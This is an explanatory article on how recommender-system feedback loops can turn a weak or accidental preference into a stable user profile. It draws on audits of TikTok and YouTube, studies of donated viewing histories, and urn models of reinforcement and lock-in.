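# Identity cascades in recommender systems: how feedback loops can turn weak preferences into fixed ones

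## What an identity cascade is and how a recommender builds a profile

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks what each user of a service sees, using predictions of how that user will respond. Video apps, social networks, shops and music services all use one. The system records responses such as clicks, likes and seconds watched, and uses them to choose what to show next, so its choices help produce the data it relies on. An identity cascade occurs when this feedback loop turns a weak or accidental preference into a stable profile of the user, and possibly into a stable taste or self-image.

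"Identity cascade" is not a standard term, and researchers mostly study parts of the idea under other names. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) use "preference amplification" for the narrowing of a user's interest toward whatever the system recommends. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) use another name in their title, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. Some researchers, including Franklin, Ashton and colleagues in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), write about preference shift or preference change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses "lock-in" for a loop between people and language models, and names the echo chambers of recommender systems as the closest analogy.

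### One cooking video, three rounds

Ruth, an invented user, has just installed a video app. The app sorts videos into ten topics and has no information about her, so it shows her every topic equally often. One of her first ten videos is about hand-pulled noodles. She lets it run for forty seconds because she is waiting for a kettle to boil, and she swipes past the other nine.

The app keeps a weight for each topic, and all the weights start at zero. The app counts forty seconds as a strong response, so it raises the cooking weight to 1. To fill the next session, it uses the softmax rule to turn the weights into shares of the feed. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each topic's weight, then divides each result by the total for all topics. Cooking now gets *e*/(*e* + 9), or 23% of the feed, up from 10%.

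In the second session, two or three videos in every ten are about cooking. Ruth watches one to the end because it is short and well made. The weight rises to 2 and cooking's share of the feed to 45%. By the third session, nearly half the feed and nearly half of what she watches are about cooking, although she likes these videos no more than a decent video about trains. The weight rises to 3 and the share to 69%.

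The step of one per session is made up, and a real system might well undo the error. If it divides videos watched by videos shown, its estimate for cooking will fall back because Ruth watches cooking videos at an unremarkable rate. Cooking will keep gaining if the system only adds up the watches. The model used by Kalimeris and colleagues applies softmax with an extra sensitivity setting that multiplies the weights. Doubling that setting in Ruth's case would raise cooking to 45% of the feed after the kettle session alone.

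### How a modern feed works

A large platform has too many items to score each one carefully for each user, so it works in stages, starting with candidate selection. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that the social network X published in 2025 and found that it gathers about 1,700 posts when a user opens the main feed. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others are selected using models of users' interests and interactions. On Facebook, a lightweight model picks out roughly 10 to 100 short videos before the main predictions begin, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* (2026).

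Next comes predicted engagement. X's 2025 ranking model estimates 15 probabilities for each post, such as the chance that this user will like it, reply to it or repost it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

The published code sets all the ranking weights to zero, and X has not released the values it uses. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders can therefore see which responses the system predicts, but not which ones raise a post's ranking. According to X's notes on its May 2026 code release, the predicted actions include dwelling on a post and viewing a video, and predicted blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights.

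The recommender ranks the candidates by score, with adjustments. X removes posts the user has already seen and lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, which slightly counteracts the kind of pile-up in Ruth's feed.

The feedback loop then works at two speeds. Recent behaviour goes straight into the next prediction. Meta lists the reels a user has recently liked, watched, shared or commented on among the inputs to all ten of the predictions it describes. Retraining is slower, because engineers refit the model only periodically, using the logged responses of everyone on the service. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) examines this slower loop, in which users' choices shape the training data and the trained models influence later choices. Ruth's forty seconds can therefore alter her next session without retraining, and after retraining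 may very slightly alter what the app predicts for people who resemble her.

Other users' behavior also shapes Ruth's profile. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) writes that most engagement prediction comes down to how similar users responded to similar posts. If people who watch noodle videos also tend to watch knife-sharpening videos, the recommender may show Ruth knife-sharpening videos too. X's 2026 retrieval model turns a user's engagement history into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, and looks for posts with nearby positions, so the profile doesn't need to contain the word "cooking".

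### Why clicks are easier to collect than judgements

Ruth's app never asked her whether she likes cooking, and it hardly needs to, because her viewing produces so much data. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves more than half a million records. He also quotes YouTube researchers who in 2016 chose to train on completed watches rather than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and surveys because they had "orders of magnitude more" of that data. He thinks the drawback is that such signals favour quick, automatic reactions over considered ones.

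Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes an attempt to bring some of the user's own judgement back into recommendations. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, Meta asked users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matched their interests. They confirmed only 48.3% of the matches identified by the company's earlier rules of thumb. Because the answers were "extremely sparse", Meta trained a small model to predict them from the main system's existing predictions, including for videos nobody had rated. With this model, precision rose to 63.2%. In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

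That result counts against the view that engagement and considered judgement always differ. But the survey question concerns a video the system has already picked, and the person answering has already spent time in the feed. Ruth's answer could show that the noodles bored her, but not what she would have chosen from a wider range of videos.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

What a feed shows, what a user watches and what she loves are separate facts, and each can change for a time while the others stay the same. People discussing recommenders often treat them as one, inferring from a feed full of cooking videos that she watches cooking, and then that she loves it.

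| Term | Meaning | How it could change alone for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | The system's stored estimate of what a user responds to | A retraining run raises her cooking estimate overnight, while she sleeps |
| Exposure | What the system puts in front of a user, watched or not | The app promotes a food festival to everyone, and she swipes past it |
| Consumption | What the user opens or watches | She has flu, the feed is its usual mix, and she is too tired to swipe the cooking videos away |
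| Preference | What the user would choose or endorse if the recommender were not selecting | She eats well at a friend's house and wants to learn to cook, without opening the app |
| Self-description | What the user tells herself and others about who she is | A colleague calls her the office foodie and she takes up the word |

Some of these gaps appear in measured data. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) examined six months of logs from a mobile news app, covering 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. For 11.29% of clicks, the article was on that day's recommendation list, compared with 9.13% predicted by a baseline drawn from the same day's candidates. Many of the clicks came by other routes, which in this app include headline modules, category tabs, search and notifications. The logs record which articles the system listed but not whether they appeared on screen, so they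 only approximate exposure. A recommender also has less control in an app with this many routes to articles than in a feed where the user only swipes, and Ruth's case is closer to the swipe-only feed.

Preference is the hardest of the five to measure. Economists often infer it from choices (revealed preference), while other researchers ask people directly (stated preference). Franklin and colleagues point out that both methods have problems, because people choose imperfectly and their answers may be dishonest or depend on how the question is worded. They also cite a formal result from 2018 by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that behaviour alone is not enough to work out both what a person prefers and how rationally they pursue it. Doing so also requires assumptions about what is good for people. Ruth's forty seconds on the noodle video, for example, could mean that she likes noodles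 or that she is bad at putting her phone down.

Researchers can look for the gap by measuring stated and revealed preferences in the same people. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, gave participants one minute with a mock feed of eight posts. It then had them divide ten coins among kinds of content according to how much of each they wanted to see. A participant who engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none showed a gap. One minute in a mock feed is a small sample of anyone's habits, but dividing coins forces a trade-off that "like" buttons do not.

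People also have preferences about their own preferences, which Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences. Ruth might freely choose cooking videos every evening and still wish she were someone who read novels. When what she chooses differs from what she endorses, anyone claiming that the feed changed her preference has to specify which of the two they mean.

How users described themselves used to be largely separate from their profiles, because they could not see the profiles, but that has begun to change. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (December 2025) announced a screen that lists the topics the company "thinks" a user cares about. Users can edit the list and post it to their Story for friends to see. By June 2026 the feature covered the whole app. Ruth could now share a list of her interests that includes "cooking", which the system inferred from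 a kettle. The announcement does not address whether people come to believe such lists.

### The four claims inside the idea

A full identity cascade requires four things to be true.

1. **Amplification.** A small signal produces a large change in the profile and the feed.
2. **Change in wanting.** What the system shows changes what the person wants.
3. **Lock-in.** The new state persists after its original cause has gone.
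4. **A better alternative missed.** By some stated standard, the person would have done better with something the loop kept out of reach.

Each of these can happen without the others. Ruth's feed might fill with noodle videos that she finds tiresome, so that she deletes the app with her tastes unchanged. That would be amplification alone. A single video about sourdough might give her a new interest for a month even if the app never shows her another, so her preferences would change without amplification. Her profile might read "cooking" for a year because the app seldom recommends anything else, which would lock in the profile even if she never cared for the subject. And she might miss a pottery channel she would have loved because it had too few viewers for the system to work out whom to recommend it to, which can happen without a feedback loop.

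The first three claims can also hold while the fourth fails. Ruth becomes a keen cook and stays one after she leaves the app, and nothing else would have suited her better. Most people would call that a good recommendation. A cascade is a loss only if the fourth claim holds. Judging that claim requires a comparison with tastes she never developed, so later arguments about it rely on the idea of a local preference maximum, a settled set of tastes that no small change would improve.

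Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, separate the loop into three parts: what users engage with, what the system shows and what users think. They found some support for each causal link between these parts, though the effects were often small or depended on the setting. They knew of no study of real users that had measured all three consistently enough to demonstrate the full loop. The algorithm governs only the link from what users engage with to what they are shown. The other two links depend on human psychology and on everything else in a person's life, which is one reason the researchers expect any such loop to level off at some point.

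### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and information cascades

A filter bubble is narrow exposure. The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term in 2011, and Stray and colleagues list five definitions, including Pariser's, and several incompatible ways of measuring it. One definition is a fall over time in the variety of a user's recommendations. Ruth's feed, at 69% cooking, meets that definition whether or not it affects her. In an identity cascade, the narrow exposure must also lead to at least a settled profile.

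An identity cascade differs from an ordinary echo chamber because it starts from a weak preference. An echo chamber reinforces a belief or interest the person already has. Kalimeris and colleagues describe a user who comes to like more of what they previously endorsed and less of what they did not. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) quotes a stricter definition from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in which an echo chamber is a social structure that actively excludes and discredits outside voices. Ruth's case involves no such hostility to outsiders, and hardly any starting conviction to reinforce.

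In an information cascade, people copy the choices of those who went before them and set aside what they know themselves, as when diners pick the busier of two restaurants because others chose it. Narayanan uses the term slightly differently, for the spread of a post through a network by resharing. An identity cascade occurs between one person and a system's estimate of that person, so it could happen to someone with no friends on the app. In practice, information and identity cascades can mix, because when Meta predicts how long a user will watch a reel, it counts how often other people have watched it to the end.

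## How much a few clicks can change a feed

Amplification is the easiest of the four claims to test because it concerns only the system, so the test needs no human participants. In a sock-puppet audit, a researcher's script opens accounts, watches some videos and skips others. If two accounts differ in one behaviour and their feeds diverge, that behaviour is the likely cause.

The clicks are only the likely cause of the change, because feeds differ even without them. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two TikTok accounts side by side on the same script and compared the hashtags on the videos they received. The hashtags overlapped by 10% on average. An audit therefore needs control accounts to measure how much feeds diverge when the accounts behave the same way.

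### Twenty-five cooking videos

For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the TikTok app on simulated Android phones. Their script searched for a topic, watched the first 25 results, and then scrolled through 200 videos on the For You page, the app's main feed. It watched every on-topic video to the end and swiped past the rest within two seconds. A baseline account didn't search and skipped every video.

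Cooking made up 44.5% of the first account's 200 videos, compared with 8.5% of the baseline feed. Sports betting also reached 44.5% and fitness reached 38%, though each made up 1.5% of the baseline feed. The true cooking shares were probably higher, because the language model that labelled the videos missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in a test.

Searching for a topic and watching 25 videos about it is a much stronger signal than Ruth's kettle. In a cleaner comparison from the same audit, Kaplan and colleagues recorded the data that a cooking account had sent to TikTok and replayed it from new accounts, which gave the copies the same viewing history without the searches. Two copies kept watching cooking videos, and 30.5% of their next 400 videos were about cooking. Two others skipped cooking videos, and their share was 16%. All four had the same history before this, so any difference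 beyond chance came from watching or skipping.

### An interest nobody planted

A longer audit more closely resembled an accidental start. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts on TikTok's website, most of them for up to an hour a day over 15 days. A language model read each video's description and transcript to check whether it matched the account's interests. If it did, a script watched the video in full, liked it and bookmarked it.

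Thirty-two of the accounts began by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 about one contested topic. Matching videos soon filled about 70% of their feeds, and nearly all of them were about cooking. Another 32 accounts started with the contested topic alone. They had shown no interest in cooking, but the script would respond to a cooking video if one turned up. Some did, with these results:

| Starting topic (eight accounts each) | Videos on that topic over 15 days | Cooking videos |
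|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Came to dominate the feed |
| Vaccines | 126 | Passed half the feed only towards the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | Overtook the starting topic after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Stayed at about a quarter of the feed |

For three out of four topics, an interest that the accounts picked up by chance outgrew the one they started with. This is fairly good evidence that a feed can amplify a chance interest, although the script responded to each cooking video more strongly than most people would. Cooking is also a common subject on TikTok, so the system had plenty of cooking videos to recommend.

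In the table, amplification also appears to depend heavily on the topic. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains the differences, since hashtags about vaccines and US politics are used about equally often. They see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. Even in the politics feeds, the share of matching videos fell to about 20% near the end of the third and sixth days, then recovered.

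Figures from other audits vary widely. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), gaming videos made up 53% of the feed for one account scripted to show an interest in gaming and 85% for another, though the second watched less than a third as many videos.

Two audits of YouTube Shorts disagree about whether viewing time affects how relevant recommendations are. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compared accounts that gave every video the same short view with accounts that watched relevant videos for longer. Small differences in viewing time made later recommendations more relevant to the starting theme. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) reports that relevance fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, whether accounts watched for 3 seconds, 15 seconds or to the end. One possible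 explanation is that an account gives no sign of what it prefers when it watches every video for the same length of time.

### Watching, liking and following

Mosnar and colleagues tested which behaviour changes a feed most. They ran pairs of accounts through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. One account in each pair watched certain videos for longer, liked some or followed their creators, and the other did not. Watching for longer had the strongest effect, followed by following creators. Liking had an effect only when the account consistently liked videos on chosen subjects.

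Watch time also mattered. Watching only part of a video had little effect. Watching it twice had about the same effect as watching it once, but watching it four times had a much larger one. When Ruth let a ten-second clip loop for forty seconds while a kettle boiled, she watched it four times, but she did this only once, whereas the scripted accounts did it for every matching video.

Earlier audits had found that following accounts influenced the feed most. TikTok may have changed since then, but the researchers found another possible reason for the difference when they requested their accounts' data from the company. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gap. Watching may have had the largest effect because the system never counted the other signals. If so, the likes and bookmarks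 in Pecher and colleagues' audit, which also used the website, may have had no effect, and watching alone could have produced those cooking feeds.

### What real histories add

The alternative to scripts is data donation, in which users download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. Donated histories show what real people saw and did over months. They have no control group, so researchers can't know what a person's feed would have contained if she had skipped a video she watched.

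In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 1,000 videos in the histories of 220 TikTok users. They counted a video as personalised if it was linked to the user's earlier activity, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked. After allowing for chance matches, they estimated that TikTok personalised 30–50% of the videos. This share was roughly stable after the first 100 videos, or about twenty minutes of viewing at twelve seconds per video.

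The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of the videos in their feeds, against 3% for the least personalised quarter. Videos from creators they followed made up 30% of their feeds, against 2%. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation. But the test is partly circular, because someone who likes many videos creates more chances for a later video to match one of them. Heavy likers would therefore score as more personalised even if TikTok ignored likes.

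Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, used histories from 100 people to test the popular belief that a like immediately brings more of the same. They used an AI model to turn 2.65 million videos into lists of numbers describing their sound and images, then compared each liked video with the videos before and after it. The next 10, 50 or 100 videos were less similar to the liked video than those just before it. This is evidence against a large immediate effect, but it doesn't show that likes have no effect. People may tend to press "like" when a run of similar videos is at its high point, after which the videos would usually look less similar anyway.

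The same histories suggest that real feeds change more over time than scripted ones. Masood and colleagues sorted the videos into 100 clusters. On a given day, a user spent about half their viewing time on their top five clusters, but about four of those five were different the next day. Over roughly five months, the top five clusters accounted for only about a fifth of viewing time. Some clusters group videos by format, such as people talking into microphones, so a user could stay on one subject while moving between clusters.

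Some topics may fade from a feed more slowly than others. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) carries a Washington Post analysis of nearly 900 US users' histories, covering 14.8 million videos. For each video, the Post compared how many of the 50 videos before it and the 50 after it were on the same topic. On average, it took 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one full video about cats or politics, and 2.2 for one about mental health.

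If the effects simply add up, those ratios imply that a topic grows when a user finishes more than roughly 1/(1 + *s*) of its videos and skips the rest, where *s* is the number of skips that cancel one watch. That threshold is 43% for cats and 31% for mental health, so a user could skip two out of three mental-health videos and still see the topic grow.

A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it does not reflect how the system works. The users also chose what to skip, so their moods and habits affect the averages. One of them, Amy Russell, said scrolling past ADHD videos did not remove them from her feed. Only about 9% of her videos were about mental health, so a feed can feel stuck on a topic that makes up a small part of it.

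### How a profile can be wrong and stable

More data often corrects a mistaken profile, but only for the kinds of video that the system continues to show.

Suppose Ruth would finish 50% of cooking videos and 80% of pottery videos. She skips the one pottery video she sees because her phone rings, and the app puts her chance of finishing another at 20%. From then on it shows her only cooking videos, and its estimate for those settles at the correct 50%. The pottery estimate stays at 20% because she never sees another pottery video. The app's predictions look accurate for the videos it shows her, but it is still wrong about which kind she would most like to watch.

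*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) calls the underlying problem exposure bias. When a user doesn't respond to an item, that does not mean they dislike it, because they may never have seen it. The paper lists collecting responses to randomly chosen items as one way to break the loop. Real systems do some random sampling, and other users' behaviour can also change an estimate, so the error about Ruth and pottery need not last.

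Film data provide a real example of a misleading profile. In *Rabbit Holes and Taste Distortion*, Zhao, Zhu and Caverlee (2021) split viewing histories by date, trained a recommender on the earlier part and compared its suggestions with what people watched later. One user's early history was mostly drama. The recommender suggested an even higher proportion of drama, but the user went on to watch mainly horror and thrillers. The user never saw the suggestions, so there was no feedback loop. In a live feed, the extra drama would have affected the next round of data.

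### Profiles that move towards other people's tastes

The errors described so far exaggerate something a user did. A profile can also move towards the tastes of the majority, as *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) showed in a simulation. The simulation started with about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film-rating service. Men made up 72% of the users and supplied 75% of the ratings.

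Mansoury and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of film recommendations. In each round, a recommender gave every user a list of films. The simulation picked a film from the list, with a probability that fell exponentially from top to bottom, and added it to the user's profile with an estimated rating. The recommender then trained on the enlarged data. They repeated the simulation with three methods: one that relied on similar users, one that learned hidden patterns in the ratings, and one that recommended the most popular films to everyone.

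All three methods favoured popular films, and the loop strengthened that tendency. If *N* existing ratings have an average film popularity of *P*, and *K* new ratings have an average of *P* + *θ*, the new overall average is

*P* + *Kθ* / (*N* + *K*)

If 100 old ratings average 50 and ten new ones average 60, the overall average rises to 50.9. The next round starts from that average, which keeps rising as long as the recommended films are more popular than those already in the data.

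The researchers described each profile by its mix of genres and measured how far it had moved from the original mix. Profiles moved further as the rounds went on, and women's moved further than men's. The gap between men's and women's genres shrank sharply, mostly because women's profiles moved toward the whole population's starting average. Men had supplied most of the ratings behind that average, but their own profiles moved slightly away from it.

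The simulated users' choices depended on a film's place in the list, not on whether they would like it, so some drift was built into the simulation. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence about real viewers. The direction of the drift is more informative because it follows from who supplied the data. Mansoury and colleagues also note that the system's representation of users' preferences changed, not the preferences themselves.

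The same limit applies to the TikTok audits. A scripted account watches its thousandth cooking video the same way it watched its first, whereas a person may get bored. When Masood and colleagues asked 68 people to rate a ten-minute TikTok session, they gave slightly higher ratings to sessions that differed more from their viewing history. Scripted accounts may therefore overstate how far a real person's feed would shift toward one topic. Scripts also have no preferences, so the audits cannot show whether a feed changes what people want.

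## When a small early lead becomes permanent

The TikTok audits found that a feed can amplify a chance interest, but that interest can later fade. Whether an early lead lasts depends on how strongly past viewing affects what the user watches next. Mathematicians study this with urn models, in which coloured balls stand for past viewing and each draw stands for a recommendation that the user watches. The models leave out nearly everything else about people and platforms, so they can show what a given kind of feedback would do but not how common it is.

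### The Pólya urn

In the 1920s, the mathematician George Pólya introduced an urn model for processes such as the spread of infectious disease. The urn starts with one red ball and one grey ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The reinforcement is proportional, so a colour with 60% of the balls has a 60% chance of being drawn next.

Early draws affect the outcome most. If the first ball is red, red's chance on the next draw rises from 50% to 67%, and red ends up with the majority in three out of four such runs. The hundredth draw changes red's share by less than one percentage point.

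After 100 draws, every count of red draws from 0 to 100 is equally likely, at 1 in 101. To see why, take any particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds. Its probability is

*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

whatever the order. Red-red-grey, for example, has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and grey-red-red has 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. There are *n*!/(*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) sequences with *k* reds, and multiplying the two expressions gives 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*.

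In the long run, the red share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as Pemantle (2007) sets out in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. One colour therefore ends above 90% in only a fifth of runs. In half of runs, both colours end between 25% and 75%.

Meta's *Instagram diversified notifications* (December 2020) uses this urn, with red marbles for action films and grey for comedies, to warn against showing people more of what they already like. Meta's engineers correctly note that after 100 draws the urn is as likely to hold 85 red marbles as 1. If all the counts are equally likely, most runs must end up mixed, so the engineers are wrong to write in the same passage that after infinitely many draws "one choice heavily dominates the other one".

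The urn model supports the weaker warning that someone who likes both genres equally could end up with an 80–20 feed by chance. Nothing in the model would move the feed back to 50–50.

### Stronger than proportional reinforcement

If a user likes two genres equally and the urn keeps every ball, one genre can take over only if a lead brings more than its proportional share of future draws. Suppose that a genre with share *x* comes up next with probability

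*x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²)

A genre with 60% of past viewing now gets 69% of the next draws, which raises its share. Once its share reaches 70%, it gets 84% of the draws. An even split can persist in principle, but any imbalance tends to grow.

If we start with one ball for each of the two genres, the first genre drawn has a 4/5 chance of being drawn again. If it keeps being drawn, its chance rises to 9/10, then 16/17, and so on. The product of all these chances is about 0.54, so in about 54% of runs the other genre never appears.

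The square is one case of a general rule in which each genre's chance is proportional to its count raised to a power *p*. Oliveira, in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, summarises what earlier mathematicians proved about such rules:

| Power *p* | Chance of the next draw at a 60% share | Long-run result for two equally liked genres |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 55% | Both shares approach 50% |
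| 1 (Pólya) | 60% | The split settles at a random value |
| 2 | 69% | After some point, one genre gets every draw |

A permanent lead need not be large. According to *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, when the power is between 1/2 and 1, one colour eventually takes a permanent lead even as the colours' shares approach equality.

Domination can also take a very long time. Oliveira proved that, when the power *p* is above 1, the chance that the losing colour still has a sizeable share after *n* draws shrinks roughly as *n*^(1 − *p*). Ten times as many draws cut that chance by about 90% when *p* = 2, but by only about 20% when *p* = 1.1. A feed with slightly more than proportional reinforcement could therefore look mixed for as long as anyone used it. But once the urn holds many balls, a lead is hard to lose, and a colour with 52% will almost certainly never fall back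 to 51%.

Suppose now that Ruth, instead of liking both genres equally, is twice as ready to respond to pottery as to cooking, and that this doubles pottery's weight in the formula. Under proportional reinforcement, pottery wins in the long run from any mixed start. Under the squared rule, where reinforcement is stronger, the outcome depends on whether pottery's share of her history is above or below one third, according to the formula in Franchini's *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025). If cooking happens to get well past two thirds of her history first, it will probably take over, even though she likes it half as much.

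### Arthur's competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur used a similar process to explain how a market can settle on one technology. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines buyers arriving in random order to choose between technologies A and B. Half initially prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, an effect economists call increasing returns.

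Suppose buyers are choosing between technologies A and B. A buyer's natural preference is worth 2 points, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its appeal (these numbers are invented). Once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and so does everyone after them. Until one technology has that lead, the gap goes up or down by one at random with each buyer, like a running score of coin tosses. One of them is certain to get 21 ahead eventually, after 441 buyers on average.

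Arthur concluded that in such markets, minor early events can decide which technology wins, and nobody can predict the winner from buyers' preferences alone. He also concluded that the winner may not be the better technology and that small incentives may not dislodge it. If returns diminish with adoption instead, a technology becomes less attractive as it gets ahead, and the effects of early events average out. Arthur's 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, helped make "lock-in" a standard term in economics.

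In *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987) proved that when an urn's draw probabilities depend on the current shares of each colour, those shares settle at stable fixed points. At a fixed point, each colour's share equals its chance of being drawn next. The point is stable if small departures from it shrink.

Arthur's model is an imperfect comparison for a feed because his buyers benefit from earlier adoption, which has improved the technology. Watching forty-nine cooking videos does not make the fiftieth any better for Ruth unless it has changed her taste, as it does in models where users' tastes drift. If her taste has not changed, the reinforcement has to come from the ranking rule.

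### How ranking magnifies a lead

The simplest way for a ranking rule to give a leading genre more than its proportional share is to show only the highest-scoring items. If cooking drew 55 of Ruth's last 100 responses and trains drew 45, a proportional system would make 55% of her feed cooking, while a system that always showed the higher-scoring genre would make it 100%. In practice, scores vary from video to video, so some train videos would still reach the top. But when a system chooses a few items from more than a thousand candidates, a small difference in average score can become a large difference in exposure.

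The softmax rule in Ruth's first three sessions also favors the leading topic more than proportionally. Under that rule, a lead of three watches makes cooking about twenty times as likely as another topic, whether the count is 3 to 0 or 103 to 100. In a Pólya urn, a count of 103 to 100 would make the two topics almost equally likely. Exponential rules like this one meet Oliveira's condition for one option to get every later draw.

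Position on the screen can have a similar effect. Suppose an app lists two videos and puts the genre with more past views first, and users tap the first video 70% of the time whatever it is. Any lead then pulls that genre's share toward 70%. Franchini describes a related model by Gelastopoulos and colleagues, in which people see how popular two options are, and the majority option gets an extra jump in appeal. If 45% of people would choose the first option when the two are equally popular, a jump of more than ten percentage points gives it a chance of keeping a majority.

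Reinforcement can also be too weak to preserve a lead. Franchini cites experiments by van de Rijt in which an initially popular but less appealing option lost its advantage. If an option has 90% of past choices but gets 70% of new ones, its share falls even if its popularity attracted some of those new choices. Van de Rijt's experiments concern people who see what others chose, so they are only indirect evidence about one person's feed.

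Even with proportional reinforcement, one type of video can also take over if the recommender uses only recent history. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) includes a simple recommender that stores a user's last ten videos and recommends each type in proportion to its share of them. If the user always follows the recommendations, chance will eventually produce ten videos of one type in a row. The other type is then no longer in the stored history, so the system never recommends it again. The Instagram engineers' conclusion would hold for a system like this, though not for the urn they described.

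### What exploration changes

Exploration can bring a lost genre back, but against strong reinforcement a small amount does not restore an even split. Return to the squared rule and let the recommender make a fraction *e* of its draws at random between the two genres. A genre with share *x* now comes up next with probability

*e*/2 + (1 − *e*) · *x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²)

To find the fixed points, write *x* as 1/2 + *d*, where *d* is the distance from an even split. The squared term becomes 1/2 + 2*d*/(1 + 4*d*²), so the probability equals the share when

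(1 − *e*) · 2*d*/(1 + 4*d*²) = *d*

One solution is *d* = 0, the even split. Dividing by *d* gives the others: 4*d*² = 1 − 2*e*, or

*x* = (1 ± √(1 − 2*e*)) / 2

Near the even split, a small lead *d* raises the next-draw probability by about 2(1 − *e*)*d*. When *e* is below one half, this increase is larger than *d*, so the lead grows and the even split is unstable.

With 20% exploration, the two stable outcomes are about 89% and 11%. The random draws alone give each genre 10%, so the ranking rule adds only about one percentage point for the losing genre. At 40% exploration the outcomes are 72% and 28%, and at 50% they merge into one. These figures come from one formula, not from measurements of any platform. The model also treats a random draw as another viewing, whereas a real system could use the response to learn what the user prefers. Field tests are a better guide to what exploration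 achieves in practice.

With proportional reinforcement, any amount of exploration eventually returns the shares to half. Pemantle gives the extreme example of an urn that gains 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. Its shares also return to half, but very slowly. On average it behaves like a Pólya urn with 0.2% exploration, and halving its distance from an even split takes about 10^150 times as many draws as have already been made, so in practice the early lead is permanent.

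A short memory makes escape much easier. In *Path Dependence* (2006), the political scientist Scott Page applies a standard theorem that a process's starting point has no effect on its long-run pattern if the process has finitely many states and fixed rules, and can get from any state to any other. A recommender with a ten-video memory and some exploration meets those conditions. At 2% exploration, a user whose last ten videos were all cooking would see the other genre about once in a hundred draws, so she could be stuck for a while but not permanently.

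A strong preference also limits the effect of chance. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) models a recommender that favours whichever of two options has drawn more interest. In this model, either option can end up with the majority only if the user's initial leaning is weak enough, and with more exploration it must be weaker still.

### When boredom restores the balance

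Repetition can also make people want something else. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that users quickly tire of very similar recommendations, and describes boredom as a negative feedback loop. The corresponding urn, which Page calls the Balancing Process, gains a ball of the opposite colour after each draw. If 60% of the balls are red, the next one added has a 40% chance of being red, so the shares return to half regardless of the early draws. Meta also includes this urn in its post, but objects that a feed run this way would never really engage the user in the short term.

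Even occasional boredom can keep a small lead from becoming permanent under the squared rule. Suppose a fraction *b* of the user's choices follow the balancing rule, which picks a genre with share *x* with probability 1 − *x*. A small lead *d* then changes the genre's probability of being chosen next by about (2 − 3*b*)*d*, which is less than *d* once *b* passes one third. For random exploration, the threshold was one half.

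Platforms can build a similar correction into the ranking. Most recommenders in use diversify their lists in some way before showing them, according to Tech Policy Press' *What is media diversity and do recommender systems have it*. InfoQ (2025) reports that when a notification is too similar to recent ones, Instagram multiplies its score by a number between 0 and 1, and that engineers can adjust how much each kind of similarity counts.

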